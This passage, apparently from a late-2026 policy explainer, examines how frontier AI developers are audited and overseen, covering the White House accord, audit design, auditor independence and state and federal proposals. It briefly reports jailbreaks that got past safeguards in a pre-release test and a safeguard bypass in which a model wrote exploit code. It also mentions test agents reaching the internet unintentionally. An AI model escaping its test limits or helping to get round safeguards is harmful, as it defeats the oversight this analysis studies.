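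An observer depends on what the company chooses to write down. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Officials could compare two summaries and notice that a risk had grown, but they have no test results of their own to check against the company's account.

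One government can take several of these roles. California observes and enforces, and will soon approve auditors. The US federal government convenes and tests, and in June 2026 it forced a company to withdraw two models. But no federal official approves auditors or safety rules for frontier AI, so the federal government has few options between asking a company to be careful and shutting its product down.

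### What did six companies promise in the White House accord?

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. Each signatory promised four layers of checks:

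- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
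- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. For now, the accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding.

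On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, CNA reported. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will implement the internal controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance.

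Under these dates, an auditor starting in December may arrive a month before the company has standards to audit against. The auditor could spend that month helping to write them, but would then be judging its own advice. For much the same reason, US law bars financial auditors from designing the accounting systems of the public companies they audit.

Each company appears free to choose its own minimum. Kumari pointed out in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could both pass their audits even if one had much weaker controls. The accord also sets no qualifications for auditors, though SAFA may eventually set them.

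The board committee will see the auditor's reports, but none of the four layers requires a company to publish them or send them to the government. The accord also leaves open who can stop a release. The committee must make sure the company fixes any problem, but the company could release the model first and fix the problem later without clearly breaking its promise.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally welcomed the accord, asked who would decide whether a company's controls were "robust", whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether officials could use export controls to punish a company. It also pointed out that a new developer that hadn't signed the accord would have no obligations under it. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to use deception law to enforce the signatories' promises, but it can't use that law to hold non-signatories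 to them.

Voluntary agreements like these may not outlast the president who arranged them. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked the 16 companies that had signed President Biden's AI commitments whether they would keep them. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which doesn't mean they had dropped the commitments. The reporter had to ask because the commitments didn't make anyone responsible for tracking whether companies kept them.

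The administration will soon have a chance to follow up on its AI accord. On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due about 1 February, the day after the January milestones, and could list which companies had met them.

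### How would an audit work?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give a detailed answer in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders with secure access to non-public information rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Their eight design principles cover the scope of risks, a view of the whole organisation, levels of assurance, access, continuous monitoring, independence, rigour and clear reporting. Many of the authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI companies, so some could gain from a larger market for audits.

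A company may wrongly claim that AI agents cannot reach the internet while it is testing them. OpenAI and Anthropic both mistakenly believed something similar in 2026.

The auditor first sets the scope. Brundage and colleagues recommend covering four kinds of risk across the whole company: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A single audit can focus on one area, but it shouldn't be limited to released products. An audit of the claim about agents has to cover any outside firm that runs tests, as well as unreleased models like the one that most of the agents in OpenAI's July test ran on.

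An auditor may also need access to the inside of a model, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, minutes of safety decisions, and staff for interviews. In this case, the auditor would want to see the network settings and logs and talk to the engineers who set up the test machines. A company can protect its secrets by showing some material only to part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Developers do not always give this much access. METR reported that it had only "limited access" for an evaluation in 2024, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025).

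The auditor then gathers evidence, and should choose its own measures instead of confirming the ones the company prefers. Reading a sample of records would be a poor choice in this case. Anthropic found three incidents when it reviewed 141,006 test sessions. If each incident took up one session, an auditor who read 1,000 sessions at random would have had only about a 2% chance of finding any of them:

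1 − (1 − 3/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.021

It would be more useful to try to connect to the internet from the test machines, or to run an automated search through every session.

In its opinion, the auditor should tell readers how much it took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on the company's information and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. For example, it might conclude that the network settings the company supplied would block internet access. At a higher level, it would also confirm that the machines used those settings. At the top level, it could rule out any significant deception by the company.

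The paper recommends level 1 audits, which match the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI, and level 2 audits as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. The signatories of the White House accord haven't committed to any level, so they could satisfy the accord with a fairly superficial audit.

The company should be able to correct factual errors before the auditor finishes, but not influence the conclusions. The published report can leave out sensitive details, while the board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the full version. Both versions should state the conditions under which their conclusions hold. If the company moved its tests to a new contractor the following week, for example, the auditor's opinion about its old test machines would no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues therefore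 want periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

### What if the company chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor that gives a company a failing assessment may lose it as a client. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they hope to keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR is one of the best-known evaluators, so this is close to an admission about its own field.

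There is good evidence from pollution auditing that auditors report less truthfully when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show that assignment alone would have been enough. Repeating a pollution measurement is also much easier than repeating a disputed test of an AI model.

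Brundage and colleagues suggest some protections that would still let companies choose their auditors. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting the new job. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and for a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards the government would approve.

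That last idea comes from finance. After the accounting scandal at Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect and discipline audit firms. American companies still pay their auditors, but an independent committee of the board, not management, must appoint them. The White House accord includes a similar committee but does not clearly give it that power, so a signatory's executives could apparently choose the auditor who checks their work.

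### Would embedded evaluators do better?

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company instead of visiting it for an audit. On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers admit such evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Six days later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could require external safety evaluators at AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

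An evaluator who was there every day could catch problems as they developed. When OpenAI's staff saw the first warnings in May, an embedded evaluator with access to the same alerts might have asked why testing continued. But asking would have achieved little unless the evaluator's contract allowed an appeal to the board or a regulator.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases inspectors at American nuclear power plants. They work beside the plant's staff but report to an agency that can shut the plant down, and the agency moves them between plants so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. By contrast, an AI company that voluntarily invites an evaluator can ask that person to leave. Companies' promises to admit evaluators would therefore be worth more if the companies published the terms, including how long evaluators may stay, who pays them and whom they may warn without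 permission.

### What would the auditor laws and proposals change?

Newsom has signed two laws that begin to regulate AI auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News. In September he ordered agencies to speed up work on both. Illinois also has a law on frontier AI safety, SB 315, which CalMatters describes as similar to California's SB 53.

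On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations that go much further. They are in a state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency prepared with help from four outside experts. Under the plan, the state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency that every large developer would have to meet during training and after release. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests, assess companies continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that was not independent or competent enough. It would also consider assigning verifiers to companies, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

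This reverses the approach of SB 53, which lets each company write its own framework and then requires the company to follow it. California would need officials who could write a good baseline and revise it often. According to the report, they would draw on national and international standards. Much of the content would therefore still come from industry guidance, but companies could no longer decide that a part of it didn't apply to them.

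The report also proposes requiring companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. The state could limit that automation. It would also add a surcharge to the fees companies pay their auditors, to fund public computing. The surcharge could backfire by giving companies a small reason to buy less auditing, unless the law fixes how much they must buy.

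None of this is binding. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation.

Congress has been considering a federal version. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The table compares its auditing rules with those in the accord and California's recommendations. Details of the draft come from Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

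| | White House accord | Federal draft of June 2026 | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The companies | Each company writes a safety plan on subjects the law requires | The state |
| Who approves auditors | Nobody | CAISI | The state |
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company, from those with a licence | Possibly the state |
| How often | Not specified | Every six months | Continuously |
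| Auditor's access | Not specified | Full access to records, staff and systems | Enough access to assess the models |

The draft would have fined companies up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, opposed that provision, while two technology trade associations supported the draft.

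The sponsors later split the draft into smaller bills. They introduced the one on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It would place more duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

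By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of companies that use AI to build new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). California could keep its own standards if they were stricter. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January has to start again. Democrats will then control the Energy and Commerce Committee, probably with Frank Pallone as chairman (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*).

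### What can government testers do with a bad result?

CAISI and UK AISI need a developer's cooperation to test its models, though not its money. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* (2026). It also works voluntarily with OpenAI and Anthropic. Congress has never formally authorised the centre (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*), so an administration could close it without changing a law.

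The two institutes, then both known as AI Safety Institutes, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, and most of these got past the built-in safeguards tested. Anthropic released the model anyway. It may have been right to, since other models of the time had the same weakness and this one was not especially dangerous. But the decision was entirely the company's, and even if the testers had found something much worse, they could only have advised Anthropic to wait.

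In June 2026, by contrast, the federal government stopped two models without using its testing system. On 2 June, Trump had signed an order for a voluntary scheme in which officials would examine frontier models before release. Later that month, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls that led the company to withdraw them. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers had got past the safeguard by asking Fable 5 to read and fix the flaws in a program's code. The model identified weaknesses and in one case wrote code to exploit them. According to TechCentral, Anthropic replied that less capable competing models could do the same.

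Lutnick used a power that Congress had created for another purpose. Commerce's authority over exports comes mainly from a 2018 law that lets it require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology to foreigners. TechCentral considered it a stretch to apply such controls to a cloud service. The 2018 law also exempts these decisions from most of the usual ways to challenge a federal agency in court. No published threshold defined what made Fable 5 too dangerous. CAISI is also part of Commerce, but no public record shows that its testers made the decision.

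Under California's recommendations, officials could order an emergency shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and then investigate and update the safety guidance.

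If Anthropic's account is right, Fable 5 would probably not have met that test, because a flaw shared by competing models is weak evidence of imminent catastrophe. Officials might have asked Anthropic to repair the safeguard rather than withdraw both models. A court could mistakenly suspend a justified order, but the judge would at least have to give reasons, which other companies could use to work out what the state considers too dangerous.

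### Who should have the final say?

Supporters of supervised self-regulation want the government to set the goal and leave the methods to specialists. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model, praised the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and having licensed verifiers compete to find better tests for it. Officials would not have to rewrite the law whenever a test became outdated, and they could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice.

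Because catastrophes are rare, a careless verifier might keep its licence for years before anyone discovered a mistake, and developers might prefer it in the meantime because it was quick and cheap. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early. The government could supervise verifiers without waiting for a disaster by repeating a random sample of their tests, a job that would suit CAISI or UK AISI.

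Unlike private verifiers, a public regulator can stop a release and doesn't need the company's business. Its rules would also apply to new developers that hadn't signed any agreement. Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator, warned that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems" while letting governments appear to act.

Opponents of a powerful regulator can point to June, when Commerce used export controls against Anthropic. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that export controls had become "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any AI company that became inconvenient. A regulator might similarly punish a president's critics or protect his friends. This danger is real, but it exists even without a new regulator, since Commerce still has the power it used in June. A law with a defined trigger and a right to go to court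 would give companies more protection than they had then.

Speed and expertise are part of the case for letting companies choose their auditors. Cato argues that government licensing has well-known problems and that companies can find knowledgeable auditors without it. Few people can test a frontier model competently, and a slow licensing office could leave some of them waiting for approval while companies released new models. An audit by an auditor the company chose could still reveal faults before anyone was hurt, and would help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident.

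Those benefits depend on auditors being willing to report bad news about the companies that pay them. Companies could still choose their auditors under a licensing system. The state could quickly grant auditors provisional licences, receive their full reports and repeat some of their tests. A lenient auditor might still attract clients, but it would risk its licence each time officials checked its work.
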